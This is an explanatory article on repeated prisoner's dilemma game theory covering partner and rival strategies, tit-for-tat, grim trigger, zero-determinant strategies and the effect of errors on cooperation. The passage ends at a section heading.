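# Can One Strategy Be Both a Partner and a Rival in a Repeated Game?

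## What do "partner" and "rival" mean in a repeated game?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Biologists, economists and psychologists use the game as a simple model of conflict between individual and shared interests. In the repeated version, the same two players play many rounds and can respond to each other's earlier moves. A strategy is a rule that specifies what a player does after any possible history of play.

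A player in a repeated game can aim to share the gains of cooperation while making sure that the other player does not benefit from cheating. A player can also aim never to score less than the other player. In *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak call strategies that achieve the first aim partners and those that achieve the second rivals, and find that most of the well-known strategies belong to one class or the other. Whether a single strategy can belong to both depends on how the two terms are defined and on whether players ever make mistakes.

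### One round, then many

A convenient version of the dilemma is the donation game, in which each player can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs for two players, Alice and Bob, are as follows (hers first):

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Alice defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists write R for the reward of mutual cooperation (here 2), T for the temptation to defect on a cooperator (3), S for the "sucker's payoff" of cooperating with a defector (−1), and P for the punishment of mutual defection (0). A prisoner's dilemma has T > R > P > S. Work on partners and rivals usually adds the condition 2R > T + S, which excludes games where the players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. In the donation game above, players who take turns average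 1 each per round, compared with 2 if they always cooperate.

In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Bob defects, she gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Either way, she keeps the 1 point she would give up by cooperating. The same is true for Bob, so both defect and get 0. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Talking beforehand does not help much. Akin (2012) observes in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that a player who has just agreed to cooperate hopes the other will keep the agreement, because that is when breaking it brings the highest payoff. Akin also warns that the payoffs measure how much a player wants each outcome, with guilt and fear of revenge already included, and should not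 be read as money. A player whom guilt would stop from defecting is therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma.

In the 1950s, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had colleagues at the RAND Corporation play a game of this kind for several rounds. The players seemed to grow more cooperative rather than settle into defection. According to Hilbe and colleagues, John Nash objected that this was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is a different game. Repetition lets players reward and punish each other. Suppose Bob starts by cooperating and then always copies Alice's previous move. If she switches from steady cooperation to steady defection, she gains 1 in the round when she switches and loses 2 in every round after it.

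By the folk theorem, if further rounds are likely enough, any pair of average payoffs that is possible in the game and gives each player at least P can arise in a Nash equilibrium. Lasting cooperation is therefore possible between self-interested players, but so are lasting defection and many unequal arrangements.

How likely further rounds are is the continuation probability, δ. After each round another follows with chance δ, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ): ten when δ is 0.9, two hundred when it is 0.995. The same arithmetic describes an endless game in which a payoff one round later counts only δ times as much. If a player earns π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on in successive rounds, the score for the whole game is

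(1 − δ)(π₀ + δπ₁ + δ²π₂ + …),

where the factor in front keeps the total on the scale of a single round, so that steady cooperation still scores 2. When δ = 1 this formula breaks down, and theorists use the long-run average instead: the total over the first n rounds divided by n, as n grows without limit. The difference matters for short-lived gains. A player who earns 3 once and 0 ever after scores 0.3 when δ is 0.9, but exactly 0 when δ is 1, because in an endless average no finite stretch of play counts for anything. The definitions below use the long-run average except where they mention discounting.

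Real players also make implementation errors, in which they carry out the opposite of the move they intended. In most models, each move has some small probability e of such an error. Each player sees the moves actually made but not the move the other intended.

### Writing a strategy down

A strategy can depend on the whole history of play, but many simple ones depend only on the last round. Such a memory-one strategy consists of five probabilities, (p₀; pCC, pCD, pDC, pDD). The first, p₀, is the probability of cooperating in the opening round. The other four are the probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. The player's own move is written first, so pCD applies when the player cooperated and the other defected. Seven strategies come up often in this literature, including tit-for-tat, which won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments.

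| Strategy | Rule | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate (AllC) | Cooperate in every round | (1; 1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Always defect (AllD) | Defect in every round | (0; 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | Cooperate first, then copy the other's last move | (1; 1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until anyone defects, then defect for ever | (1; 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Generous TFT | Play as in TFT, but answer a defection with cooperation with chance q | (1; 1, q, 1, q) |
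| Tit-for-two-tats | Defect only after the other has defected twice running | Needs two rounds of memory |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Repeat the last move if it earned T or R, otherwise switch | (1; 1, 0, 0, 1) |

### What makes a partner

Alice's strategy is a partner if it meets two conditions. First, when Bob uses the same strategy, both earn R. Second, whatever other strategy Bob uses, he cannot earn more than R, and he can earn R only if Alice does too. The second condition must hold even if Bob remembers every round and knows Alice's strategy in advance. Two players with the same partner strategy are therefore in a Nash equilibrium, since neither can earn more than R (2 per round) by switching strategies.

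Win-stay lose-shift meets both conditions in the donation game with benefit 3 and cost 1. If Alice uses it and Bob always defects, she alternates between cooperating, which earns her −1, and defecting, which earns her 0. Bob earns 3 and 0 in those rounds, so he averages 1.5 while Alice averages −0.5. He would have averaged 2 by cooperating. A partner strategy ensures that Bob earns less by exploiting Alice than by cooperating, but he can still earn much more than she does.

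Generous TFT shows why the clause about Alice's own payoff is needed. Each time Bob defects against a generous player, he saves the cost of 1 but lowers the chance that Alice cooperates next round from 1 to q. Her cooperation is worth 3 to him, so defecting gains him 1 and loses him 3(1 − q). When q is below 2/3, he loses more than he gains, and generous TFT is a partner. When q = 2/3, the gain and loss cancel, so Bob averages 2 whatever he does. He cannot earn more than R, but he can defect in every round and still average 2 while Alice averages −2/3. Akin calls a cooperative plan "of Nash type" if it keeps Bob from earning more than R. Partners are the plans Akin calls "good", which also let Bob earn R only when Alice does.

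Always cooperate fails because Bob can earn 3 a round by defecting every time. Tit-for-two-tats also fails, though less obviously. If Bob alternates between defecting and cooperating, he never defects twice in a row, so Alice never retaliates. He averages 2.5 a round and she averages 0.5.

### What makes a rival

Alice's strategy is a rival if her payoff is never below Bob's, whatever strategy he uses. This definition doesn't guarantee either player any particular payoff. For example, "always defect" is a rival strategy, but two players who both use it earn nothing.

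The gap between the players' total payoffs changes only when one cooperates and the other defects. If Bob exploits Alice by defecting while she cooperates, the gap moves by T − S, here 4 points, in his favour. If she exploits him, it moves 4 points in hers. In Akin's equation, Bob's average payoff minus Alice's equals T − S times the difference between the share of rounds in which he exploits her and the share in which she exploits him. So a rival strategy for Alice is one that prevents Bob from exploiting her more often, over the long run, than she exploits him.

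We can compare the two classes by plotting Alice's average payoff on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. The possible payoff pairs fill a diamond with corners at (0, 0), (3, −1), (2, 2) and (−1, 3). If Alice uses a partner strategy, Bob earns less than 2 at every point he can reach except (2, 2). Some of those points may lie above the diagonal, where he earns more than she does. If she uses a rival strategy, he can reach only points on or below the diagonal. How much of that region he can reach depends on her strategy. If she always defects, he can reach only the edge from (0, 0) to (3, −1), where he loses 1 each time he cooperates and gets nothing in return.

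Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, call a strategy that is both a partner and a rival a friendly rival. The players' joint payoff in a round is 4, 2 or 0, so their average payoffs can add up to at most 4. If Bob never earns more than Alice, he earns at most 2 on average, and he reaches 2 only if she does too. To show that a rival strategy is also a partner, it is therefore enough to check that it earns R against itself. The difficulty is getting two players who use a rival strategy to start cooperating and keep cooperating.

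### The same aims when hands slip

Both definitions need restating once players make errors, and Murase and Baek use a pair of tests for this.

The first test is efficiency. Suppose two players use the same strategy and each slips with probability e. The strategy is efficient if the long-run share of rounds in which both cooperate approaches 100% as e shrinks towards zero. The long-run average is taken before e shrinks, and this order matters because an endless game contains infinitely many slips for any e above zero. The players must therefore return to cooperation after a slip, and quickly compared with the time between slips. Efficiency alone is easy to achieve, since a strategy of always cooperating passes the test.

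The other test is defensibility. Alice's strategy is defensible if Bob cannot earn more than she does when the error probability is zero, whatever the opening moves, including ones her strategy would never choose. For a deterministic strategy with limited memory, this can be tested by checking loops. Alice can distinguish only a finite number of recent histories, so one of them must eventually recur, and the moves in between form a loop that Bob can repeat as often as he likes. If every such loop contains at least as many rounds in which she exploits him as rounds in which he exploits her, he can never build a lasting lead.

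Strategies are tested from every possible starting point because an error can put the players in a situation that neither meant to reach. For example, a player who repeats their own last move will always defect if they start with defection, which makes them a rival. If they start with cooperation, they will always cooperate, and Bob can gain 3 a round while they lose 1. A single mistaken cooperation is enough to turn the first case into the second. A strategy that is defensible from every starting point remains a rival in the limit of rare errors, and one that is also efficient is a friendly rival.

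### Other names, other definitions

Terminology varies between papers, and some of the differences affect which strategies count as partners. *Partners or rivals?* (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund, 2015) uses "competitive" for rival, with the same meaning as here, but requires partners to be "nice" as well, which means never the first to defect. For example, two players using win-stay lose-shift with an opening defection both defect once, then switch and cooperate from then on. Their long-run average payoff is R, so the strategy is still a partner in the undiscounted sense, but it is not nice. With δ below 1, the first-round defection lowers their average payoff below R.

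"Unbeatable" has more than one meaning. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, call a strategy "essentially unbeatable" if the opponent's total lead, after any number of rounds and from any opening move, never exceeds the largest gap that one round can produce. In the donation game with benefit 3 and cost 1, that gap is 4 points. This is stricter than being a rival, which only limits the opponent's lead in long-run average payoff. A total lead that grew more and more slowly could pass every fixed bound while the average lead per round shrank to zero. Ueda (2021), in *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy*, distinguishes the two by calling the condition on averages "weakly unbeatable", and notes that others call it competitive or rival.

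Definitions also differ in how they treat the opening move. In *Unbeatable imitation of a friend*, Ueda (2025) defines unbeatable strategies by their average payoffs but requires the guarantee to hold for every first move by the player using the strategy, and says this makes them similar to rivals but not the same. For example, a player who starts with defection and then repeats their own last move is a rival but is not unbeatable. Yet *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (2022) treats "unbeatable" and "rival" as synonyms. The version that covers every first move is the useful one for a strategy that has to survive mistakes, and defensibility includes that condition.

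### Forgive or punish?

Suppose Alice and Bob have cooperated for a hundred rounds, and then Bob defects, perhaps by accident. If it was an accident, he is willing to cooperate again, and Alice has to let them return to cooperation if she wants the benefits of a partner strategy. If she retaliated forever, each of them would earn 2 fewer points per round than if they cooperated.

But Bob may have defected on purpose. He is now 4 points ahead, and he may try again. A single unpunished defection doesn't lower Alice's average over an endless game, but her strategy is a fixed rule. If it ignores this defection, it will ignore the same defection whenever the same recent history recurs, and Bob can make that history recur forever. To be a rival, Alice must therefore punish him.

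As Murase and Baek put it, Alice has to forgive the mistaken defection and punish the malicious one "without knowing Bob's intention". She has only the record of moves, which is identical in the two cases when Bob defects, so her strategy must prescribe the same next move in both.

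## When are tit-for-tat and grim trigger both partner and rival?

Tit-for-tat (TFT) and grim trigger are each both a partner and a rival if nobody makes mistakes and every round counts equally (δ = 1). TFT does this by making the two players' average payoffs equal, and grim trigger does it by letting Bob exploit Alice at most once. If δ is below 1, neither is exactly a rival, nor is any other partner strategy.

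### Why a cooperative rival is also a partner

A rival strategy that earns R against itself is also a partner, and the argument given for the donation game works for other payoffs too. If Alice uses a rival strategy, her average payoff πA is at least Bob's average payoff πB. The two players together never earn more than 2R in a round, so 2πB ≤ πA + πB ≤ 2R. Bob therefore earns at most R on average, and he earns R only if Alice does too.

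The proof covers players with any amount of memory and strategies that randomise, but it requires 2R > T + S. If T were 6 instead of 3, with the other payoffs unchanged, Bob could alternate between defecting and cooperating against TFT, earning 6 and −1 in turn. Alice would earn the same on average, so TFT would still be a rival. But they would each average 2.5, which is more than R, so TFT would no longer be a partner.

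Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both start by cooperating and keep cooperating when playing against a copy of themselves, so we only need to show that they are rivals.

### Tit-for-tat makes the payoffs equal

Bob gains 4 points on Alice each time he exploits her and loses 4 each time she exploits him. Suppose Alice uses TFT and Bob exploits her. She defects from the next round through the first round in which he cooperates, so she exploits him in that round. She then cooperates again, which gives him another chance to exploit her. Their exploitations therefore alternate, starting with Bob's. After any number of rounds, his total lead is either 4 or 0, so his average lead per round approaches 0 as the game goes on.

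There is a more general way to get this result, which also covers strategies that randomise. It counts how often Alice changes her move. She can't switch from cooperation to defection twice without switching back in between, so over any stretch of play the numbers of switches in the two directions differ by at most one. In the long run the two kinds of switch are equally frequent. If Alice uses a memory-one strategy, this gives

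(1 − pCC)vCC + (1 − pCD)vCD = pDC vDC + pDD vDD,

where vCC, vCD, vDC and vDD are the long-run shares of rounds with each outcome, Alice's move first. The left side is the rate at which she switches to defection and the right side is the rate at which she switches back. Hilbe and colleagues call this Akin's identity, after Akin. It holds against any strategy of Bob's, however long his memory.

For TFT, pCC and pDC are 1 and the other two probabilities are 0, so the identity reduces to vCD = vDC. Bob exploits Alice exactly as often as she exploits him, and they earn the same.

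This argument has a technical gap because long-run shares need not exist. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, gives an example in which Bob plays TFT and his opponent cooperates and defects in alternating blocks, each ending at three times the round number where it began. The opponent's share of cooperation then swings forever between about three quarters and one quarter, and in the donation game both players' running averages swing between about 1.5 and 0.5. Ueda proves a version of the identity that avoids this problem, in which the expected totals on the two sides differ by at most 1 after any number of rounds. With TFT, neither player's expected total lead therefore ever exceeds T − S, or 4 points, even if neither player's average converges.

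### Grim trigger lets Bob win once

Grim trigger has pCC = 1 and the other three probabilities equal to 0. Akin's identity then gives vCD = 0, where vCD is the share of rounds in which Bob exploits Alice. He can exploit her only once, because she never cooperates again, and a single gain of 4 points doesn't change the average over infinitely many rounds.

Against TFT, Bob can average any payoff between 0 and 2, but Alice always averages the same as he does, so TFT can never beat an opponent in the long run. Against grim trigger, he averages 2 if he always cooperates. Once he has defected, he averages 0 at best, and each time he cooperates after that, he loses 1 point and Alice gains 3. Grim trigger can therefore beat an opponent in the long run, as when Bob defects once and then cooperates for ever, which gives Alice an average of 3 and him an average of −1.

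Many strategies are both partner and rival, although Hilbe and colleagues single out TFT as the compromise between the two. A memory-one strategy is a rival if pDD = 0, pCD < 1 and pCD + pDC ≤ 1, because Akin's identity then implies that (1 − pCD)vCD ≤ pDC vDC ≤ (1 − pCD)vDC, and so vCD ≤ vDC. If it also opens with cooperation and has pCC = 1, it cooperates with itself and is a partner as well. TFT and grim trigger are two extreme members of this family, which also includes the strategy with pCD = pDC = ½.

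TFT is, however, the only reactive strategy that is both a partner and a rival. A reactive strategy responds only to the other player's last move, cooperating with probability p after a cooperation and q after a defection. Hilbe and colleagues show that with δ = 1, such a strategy is a rival exactly when q = 0 and, with this example's payoffs, a partner when p = 1 and q is below 2/3. Both conditions hold only when p = 1 and q = 0. Even then, the opening move matters, because two players who both open with defection and then copy each other never cooperate.

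### What changes when later rounds count for less

When δ is below 1, the players can't make up in later rounds for what they lose from a defection in the first round, so a partner has to start by cooperating.

Suppose Alice cooperates in the first round and Bob always defects. Bob leads by T − S after that round. Alice can catch up only by defecting in a round when Bob cooperates, which he never does. Bob therefore finishes ahead by at least (1 − δ)(T − S), so Alice's strategy is not a rival. This argument applies to every partner, whatever its memory, so no strategy can be exactly both when δ is below 1. Hilbe and colleagues contrast "nice" partners with "cautious" rivals, which are never the first to cooperate.

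How far does TFT fall short? Number the rounds from 0 and let xₜ be 1 if Bob defects in round t and 0 if he cooperates. Alice's move in round t copies Bob's in round t − 1, so his gain on her in that round is (T − S)(xₜ − xₜ₋₁). In round 0 she cooperates, so x₋₁ counts as 0. Let D be his discounted frequency of defection:

D = (1 − δ)(x₀ + δx₁ + δ²x₂ + …).

The same sum with every term one round later equals δD. Subtracting it gives

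πB − πA = (T − S)(D − δD) = (1 − δ)(T − S)D.

D is at most 1, so Bob's lead in the donation game can't exceed 0.4 per round at δ = 0.9, or 0.04 at δ = 0.99. At δ = 0.9, he reaches that limit by always defecting. He earns 3 in the first round and 0 afterwards, for a score of 0.3, while Alice earns −1 and then 0, for a score of −0.1. If he alternates instead, starting with a defection, D is 1/1.9 and his lead is about 0.21.

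Every partner loses to "always defect" by at least as much as TFT can lose to any opponent. So no partner can guarantee a smaller loss than TFT. Grim trigger has the same maximum loss, because Bob can exploit it only once, and he gains the most by doing so in the first round.

TFT becomes an exact rival if it opens with defection. If Alice defects first and then copies Bob, his lead becomes (1 − δ)(T − S)(D − 1), which is never positive. But if both players use this strategy, they defect forever and earn nothing.

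Dimou and McAvoy (2025) prove in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* that no strategy, however complex, can guarantee equal payoffs at δ below 1. They show that one player alone can enforce a symmetric relation between payoffs, such as equality, either at every horizon, including a single round, or only in the infinite game. Alice can't guarantee equality in a single prisoner's dilemma without knowing Bob's move, so in the repeated game she can do so only at δ = 1.

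### How likely must another round be?

Being a partner is much less demanding than being a rival, because it only requires that Bob lose more later than he gains by defecting. A strategy can therefore be a partner even with substantial discounting. Hilbe and colleagues worked out the exact conditions for memory-one strategies in 2015. For TFT, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift, we only need to check two plans that Bob might follow.

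A player could defect in every round. Against TFT or grim trigger, he earns 3 in the first round and 0 in every later round. His score is 3(1 − δ), which is below 2 if δ is above 1/3. Against win-stay lose-shift, he alternates between earning 3 and 0. His score is then 3/(1 + δ), which is below 2 only if δ is above 1/2.

Bob's other plan is to defect when Alice cooperates and cooperate when she defects. Against TFT, he alternates between earning 3 and −1, so his score is (3 − δ)/(1 + δ), which is again less than 2 only when δ exceeds 1/3. Against the other two strategies, he earns 3 once and −1 in every later round, so his score is less than 2 whenever δ exceeds 1/4.

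| Alice's strategy | Partner if δ is above | Bob's largest lead at δ = 0.9 | At δ = 0.99 | At δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 1/3 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1/3 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1/2 | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2 |
| Always defect | Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a δ of 1/3, the game lasts only one and a half rounds on average, and with a δ of 1/2, it lasts two. These low thresholds depend on the payoffs. In general, TFT needs δ to exceed both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S), so when the temptation to defect is larger, the expected game must be longer.

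For practical purposes, TFT and grim trigger can still be called both partner and rival in a long game without mistakes. They fully meet the definition of a partner, and the lead they concede is a small part of the points at stake. Win-stay lose-shift, by contrast, concedes about 2 points per round however long the game is.

### Zero-determinant strategies

TFT belongs to a class of memory-one strategies that let one player enforce a linear relation between the two players' payoffs. William Press and Freeman Dyson described this class in 2012 and called its members zero-determinant (ZD) strategies, because a determinant in their derivation becomes zero.

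Akin's identity gives a simpler derivation. Moving everything to one side, it says that the four numbers pCC − 1, pCD − 1, pDC and pDD average to zero when each is weighted by how often its outcome occurs. Alice chooses these numbers. Suppose that she chooses them so that, for each outcome, the number equals

α × (her payoff) + β × (Bob's payoff) + γ

for some constants α, β and γ. Then the long-run average of this expression must be zero too, so απA + βπB + γ = 0, whatever Bob does. Her choice is limited only by the requirement that all four probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

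For TFT, the four numbers are 0, −1, 1 and 0. Alice's payoff minus Bob's for the same outcomes is 0, −4, 4 and 0. Each number is a quarter of the corresponding payoff difference, so the average difference is zero. Grim trigger's numbers are 0, −1, 0 and 0. No choice of α, β and γ produces them, so grim trigger is not a ZD strategy, although it is a rival.

Dimou and McAvoy write an important family of enforceable relations as

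κ − πA = χ(κ − πB),

where κ lies between P and R, and χ is at least 1. If κ = P and χ is above 1, the strategy is extortionate: Alice's surplus over P is χ times as large as Bob's. If κ = R, the strategy is generous: she falls short of R by χ times as much as he does. At χ = 1 the constant κ cancels and the relation becomes πA = πB, which is TFT's. The extortionate and generous strategies meet there.

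The donation game gives a neat example with χ = 2. Each of the strategies below responds only to Bob's last move.

| Alice's strategy | Chance she cooperates after his cooperation | After his defection | Relation enforced | Payoffs if Bob always cooperates (hers, his) | If Bob always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate | 5/7 | 0 | πA = 2πB | 2.29, 1.14 | 0, 0 |
| TFT | 1 | 0 | πA = πB | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
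| Generous | 1 | 2/7 | 2 − πA = 2(2 − πB) | 2, 2 | −0.29, 0.86 |

The extortionate strategy makes Alice a rival. Bob does best by cooperating in every round, although she then gets twice as much as he does. If he gradually adjusts his play to earn more, her payoff rises twice as fast as his. But when two extortioners meet, each must get twice as much as the other, so both get zero. In experiments that Hilbe and colleagues describe, an extortionate program outscored every human opponent but earned less on average than a generous one.

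The generous strategy in the table is generous TFT with q = 2/7. It is a partner but not a rival, because Bob can earn more than his opponent by defecting, though he then earns less than 2. At q = 2/3, Bob earns 2 whatever he does, and generous TFT is another kind of ZD strategy, called an equaliser because it fixes the other player's payoff.

If two players both use a strategy that is more extortionate than TFT, they no longer cooperate fully with each other, and a player who uses a more generous strategy than TFT may earn less than the opponent.

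### Which other games have unbeatable imitators?

TFT copies the other player's last move, so it can be used in any symmetric game, including games with more than two moves. Duersch and colleagues proved that TFT is essentially unbeatable in such a game if and only if the game is a potential game. Essentially unbeatable means that an opponent's total lead never exceeds the largest payoff gap possible in a single round.

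In a potential game, there is a single function of both players' moves that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever only that player changes their move. A symmetric two-player game is a potential game exactly when we can give each move x a strength f(x) such that a player who chooses x against y outscores the other by f(x) − f(y). In the donation game, defection has strength 4 and cooperation has strength 0.

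These strengths explain why TFT is safe. If Bob plays x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and Alice opens with y₀, his total lead is

[f(x₀) − f(y₀)] + [f(x₁) − f(x₀)] + [f(x₂) − f(x₁)] + …

Almost everything cancels, leaving the strength of Bob's latest move minus the strength of Alice's first move. This difference can't exceed the largest gap from one round.

If no such strengths exist, there are three moves for which the gaps don't cancel when Bob cycles through them. Reversing the cycle reverses the sign of the total, so one direction gives him a gain, and he can repeat it forever.

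Every symmetric game with two moves is a potential game. One example is chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. With Duersch and colleagues' payoffs, both get 3 if they swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If Alice plays TFT, Bob can get 3 points ahead of her once, but he has to swerve while she goes straight before he can do it again. Many economic models are also potential games, including contributions to a public good and a duopoly with linear demand in which two firms choose how much to produce.

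Potential games also protect a wider class of imitators. This class includes any player who copies the opponent's move after earning less than the opponent, and otherwise either copies that move or repeats their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, TFT, grim trigger and "always defect" belong to this class, but tit-for-two-tats and win-stay lose-shift do not.

#### Rock-paper-scissors

Imitation fails in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the winner of each round gains 1 point and the loser loses 1. Alice plays TFT, so she copies Bob's previous move, and Bob can always choose the move that beats it. When she plays rock, he plays paper, then scissors against her paper, then rock against her scissors, and wins every round. His lead grows by 2 points a round without limit. No assignment of strengths could prevent this, because paper would have to be stronger than rock, scissors stronger than paper, and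 rock stronger than scissors.

A more selective imitator does no better here. Under the rule "imitate if better", Alice copies Bob only if he has just outscored her and otherwise repeats her own move. Since Bob wins every round, she always copies him. Ueda points out that in the prisoner's dilemma this rule is grim trigger. Alice switches to defection once Bob has exploited her, and after that he can never outscore her.

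Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Unbeatable Imitation*, found that Bob can exploit this rule without limit if and only if the game contains a generalised rock-paper-scissors cycle, meaning a set of moves in which every move loses to some other move in the set. If Alice starts inside such a set, Bob always has a winning reply in the set, and she stays there by copying it. For the converse, Bob has no reason to play a losing move, since Alice wouldn't copy it. An unlimited lead in a game with finitely many moves therefore requires him to repeat a cycle in which he wins every round, and the moves in that cycle form such a set. The name used here for the rule comes from the journal version, *Unbeatable imitation* (2012); the earlier version calls the rule "imitate-the-best".

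The two conditions give different results if we change one rule of rock-paper-scissors, so that rock against scissors is a draw. Scissors now never loses. An "imitate if better" player who starts with rock can lose to paper and then to scissors, but after that she plays scissors forever. She has lost 4 points in total, twice the gap from one round, so the rule isn't essentially unbeatable in this game. But her loss is bounded, so her long-run average is no lower than Bob's. A TFT player does worse, because she copies Bob even when he returns from scissors to rock. He can therefore cycle through rock, paper and scissors, winning two rounds out of three and drawing the other. In an equivalent game, Ueda calculates that TFT loses 2/3 of a point per round.

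Imitation fails in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, but a player can still avoid falling behind by choosing each move at random with equal probability, as *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* notes.

### Unbeatable imitation and control over payoffs

Ueda proved in 2021 that in symmetric two-player games, TFT is a "fair" ZD strategy, one that enforces equal payoffs for the two players, if and only if the game is a potential game. Combined with the theorem of Duersch and colleagues, this means that TFT is unbeatable in exactly the games where it is a fair ZD strategy.

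The strengths of the moves connect the two results. Each time Alice copies Bob, the strength of her move changes by f(Bob's move) − f(her move), which is the amount by which he has just outscored her. The strength of her move can't rise or fall indefinitely, so these amounts must average to zero.

*Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of Zero-Determinant Strategies* (Ueda, 2022) gives a general test for when ZD strategies exist. To enforce equal payoffs, Alice needs one move that never leaves her behind in a round and another that never leaves her ahead. She can then correct any imbalance by shifting between them. In the prisoner's dilemma, these moves are defection and cooperation, respectively.

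Every symmetric two-player game without a generalised rock-paper-scissors cycle passes this test, apart from trivial games in which the players always earn the same. The strongest and weakest moves satisfy its conditions. So fair ZD strategies exist wherever "imitate if better" is unbeatable. They also exist in some games where it can be beaten, such as Ueda's example of rock-paper-scissors with two extra moves that draw against everything. The original cycle lets Bob exploit an imitator, but Alice can use the extra moves to keep the payoffs equal. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no ZD strategies.

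The result depends on whom a player imitates. Ueda's 2025 paper considers two groups playing the same game side by side. Alice copies a friend who has the same role in the other group, and wants to do at least as well as that friend. In Ueda's example, they work for the same firm, one responsible for apple juice and the other for orange juice. Imitation guarantees that she will do at least as well only if each player's payoff depends on their own move alone. A fair ZD strategy requires only a best and a worst move whose payoffs don't depend on what the others do.

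The prisoner's dilemma meets neither condition. If Alice and her friend both cooperate in every round, but his opponent cooperates and hers defects, he earns 2 a round and she earns −1. Copying her friend would not punish her opponent for exploiting her.

TFT's guarantee can also fail if the game changes from round to round. Nakamura and Ueda (2026), in *On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma*, study two alternating games that average out to a prisoner's dilemma, and prove that TFT doesn't always equalise payoffs in them. The two players still exploit each other equally often, but exploiting the other player may be worth more in one game than in the other, so Bob can gain by choosing when to defect.

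### Unbeatable does not mean efficient

None of these theorems about unbeatable strategies establishes how much the players earn, because payoffs can be equal whether both do well or both do badly.

Duersch and colleagues cite a result by the economist Fernando Vega-Redondo on markets in which every firm copies whichever one made the most profit. If the firms occasionally make small mistakes, their output eventually settles at the competitive level. No firm falls behind the others, but they all earn less than they would if they agreed to restrict output.

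In the prisoner's dilemma, two tit-for-tat players earn 2 each per round if both open with cooperation. If one opens with defection, they take turns exploiting each other and average 1 each. If both open with defection, they earn 0. Grim trigger is more fragile, since if either player defects in the opening round, both average 0. In every case, neither player beats the other in the long run. The strategies are efficient only if both players start by cooperating, and a single accidental defection later on is also enough to end steady cooperation.

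## Why do mistakes stop simple strategies from being both?

In the donation game with benefit 3 and cost 1, two tit-for-tat (TFT) players earn 2 each per round as long as neither makes a mistake. Even a tiny chance of mistakes lowers their long-run average to 1 and leaves two grim trigger players with almost nothing. Both strategies still stop an opponent from getting ahead. More forgiving strategies recover from mistakes, but an opponent can exploit them.

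### Two tit-for-tat players after one slip

Suppose Alice and Bob both use TFT and have been cooperating, and then Bob defects by accident.

| | Slip | Next round | Next | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| **Bob** | Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| **Payoffs (hers, his)** | −1, 3 | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 3, −1 |

Each player copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting and average a payoff of 1 each. Only another mistake can end this. If the player who was about to defect cooperates by accident, both cooperate in that round and cooperation resumes. If the player who was about to cooperate defects by accident, both keep defecting until one of them cooperates by accident, which starts the alternation again.

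When the error probability e is small, one of the players slips in a fraction of about 2e of the rounds. A slip during steady cooperation or steady defection starts an alternation, and a slip during an alternation leads to cooperation or defection with equal chance. In the long run, the players therefore spend a quarter of their time cooperating, a quarter defecting and half alternating. The four outcomes of a round are equally common, so each player averages (2 − 1 + 3 + 0)/4 = 1. Murase and Baek, in *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* (2020), point out that two players who chose every move by tossing a coin would do as well.

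This result holds for every error rate strictly between 0 and 1. When two TFT players make no errors, no two of the four possible outcomes lead to the same next outcome, so if all four are equally common in one round, they are equally common in the next. They also stay equally common with errors, as long as an error is as likely to turn cooperation into defection as the reverse.

The error rate affects only how quickly cooperation decays. Both players have the same chance of cooperating in any given round. If that chance is x in one round, it is e + (1 − 2e)x in the next, and working forward from the first round gives an expected payoff in round n of

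1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.01, half of the extra point is lost after about 34 rounds. TFT can therefore still do well with another TFT player in a short game. At a continuation probability of δ = 0.9, two TFT players who make mistakes in 1% of their moves score 1.83 per round. At δ = 0.995, when they expect 200 rounds, they score only 1.20.

The sudden change at e = 0 also appears in models of evolving populations. In *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025), repetition strongly favours cooperation among deterministic reactive strategies if nobody makes mistakes, but gives cooperation no advantage at any positive error rate.

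### Grim trigger after one slip

Two grim trigger players do worse. The first mistake by either player ends cooperation, and with e = 0.01 this happens after about 50 rounds on average. If "for ever" is taken literally, they then cooperate only by accident, and each averages 2e, or 0.02.

The memory-one version of grim trigger, (1; 1, 0, 0, 0), cooperates if both players cooperated in the previous round and defects otherwise. After an error ends cooperation, two players who use it can resume only if both cooperate by accident in the same round, which has probability e². While they are cooperating, they stop with probability about 2e per round, so they lose cooperation far more quickly than they regain it. Both cooperate in a fraction e/2 of all rounds, or 0.5% when e = 0.01, and each earns an average of about 0.03 per round. Making errors rarer doesn't help, because the accidents that restore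 cooperation become rarer even faster than those that end it.

### Mistakes barely affect the rival role

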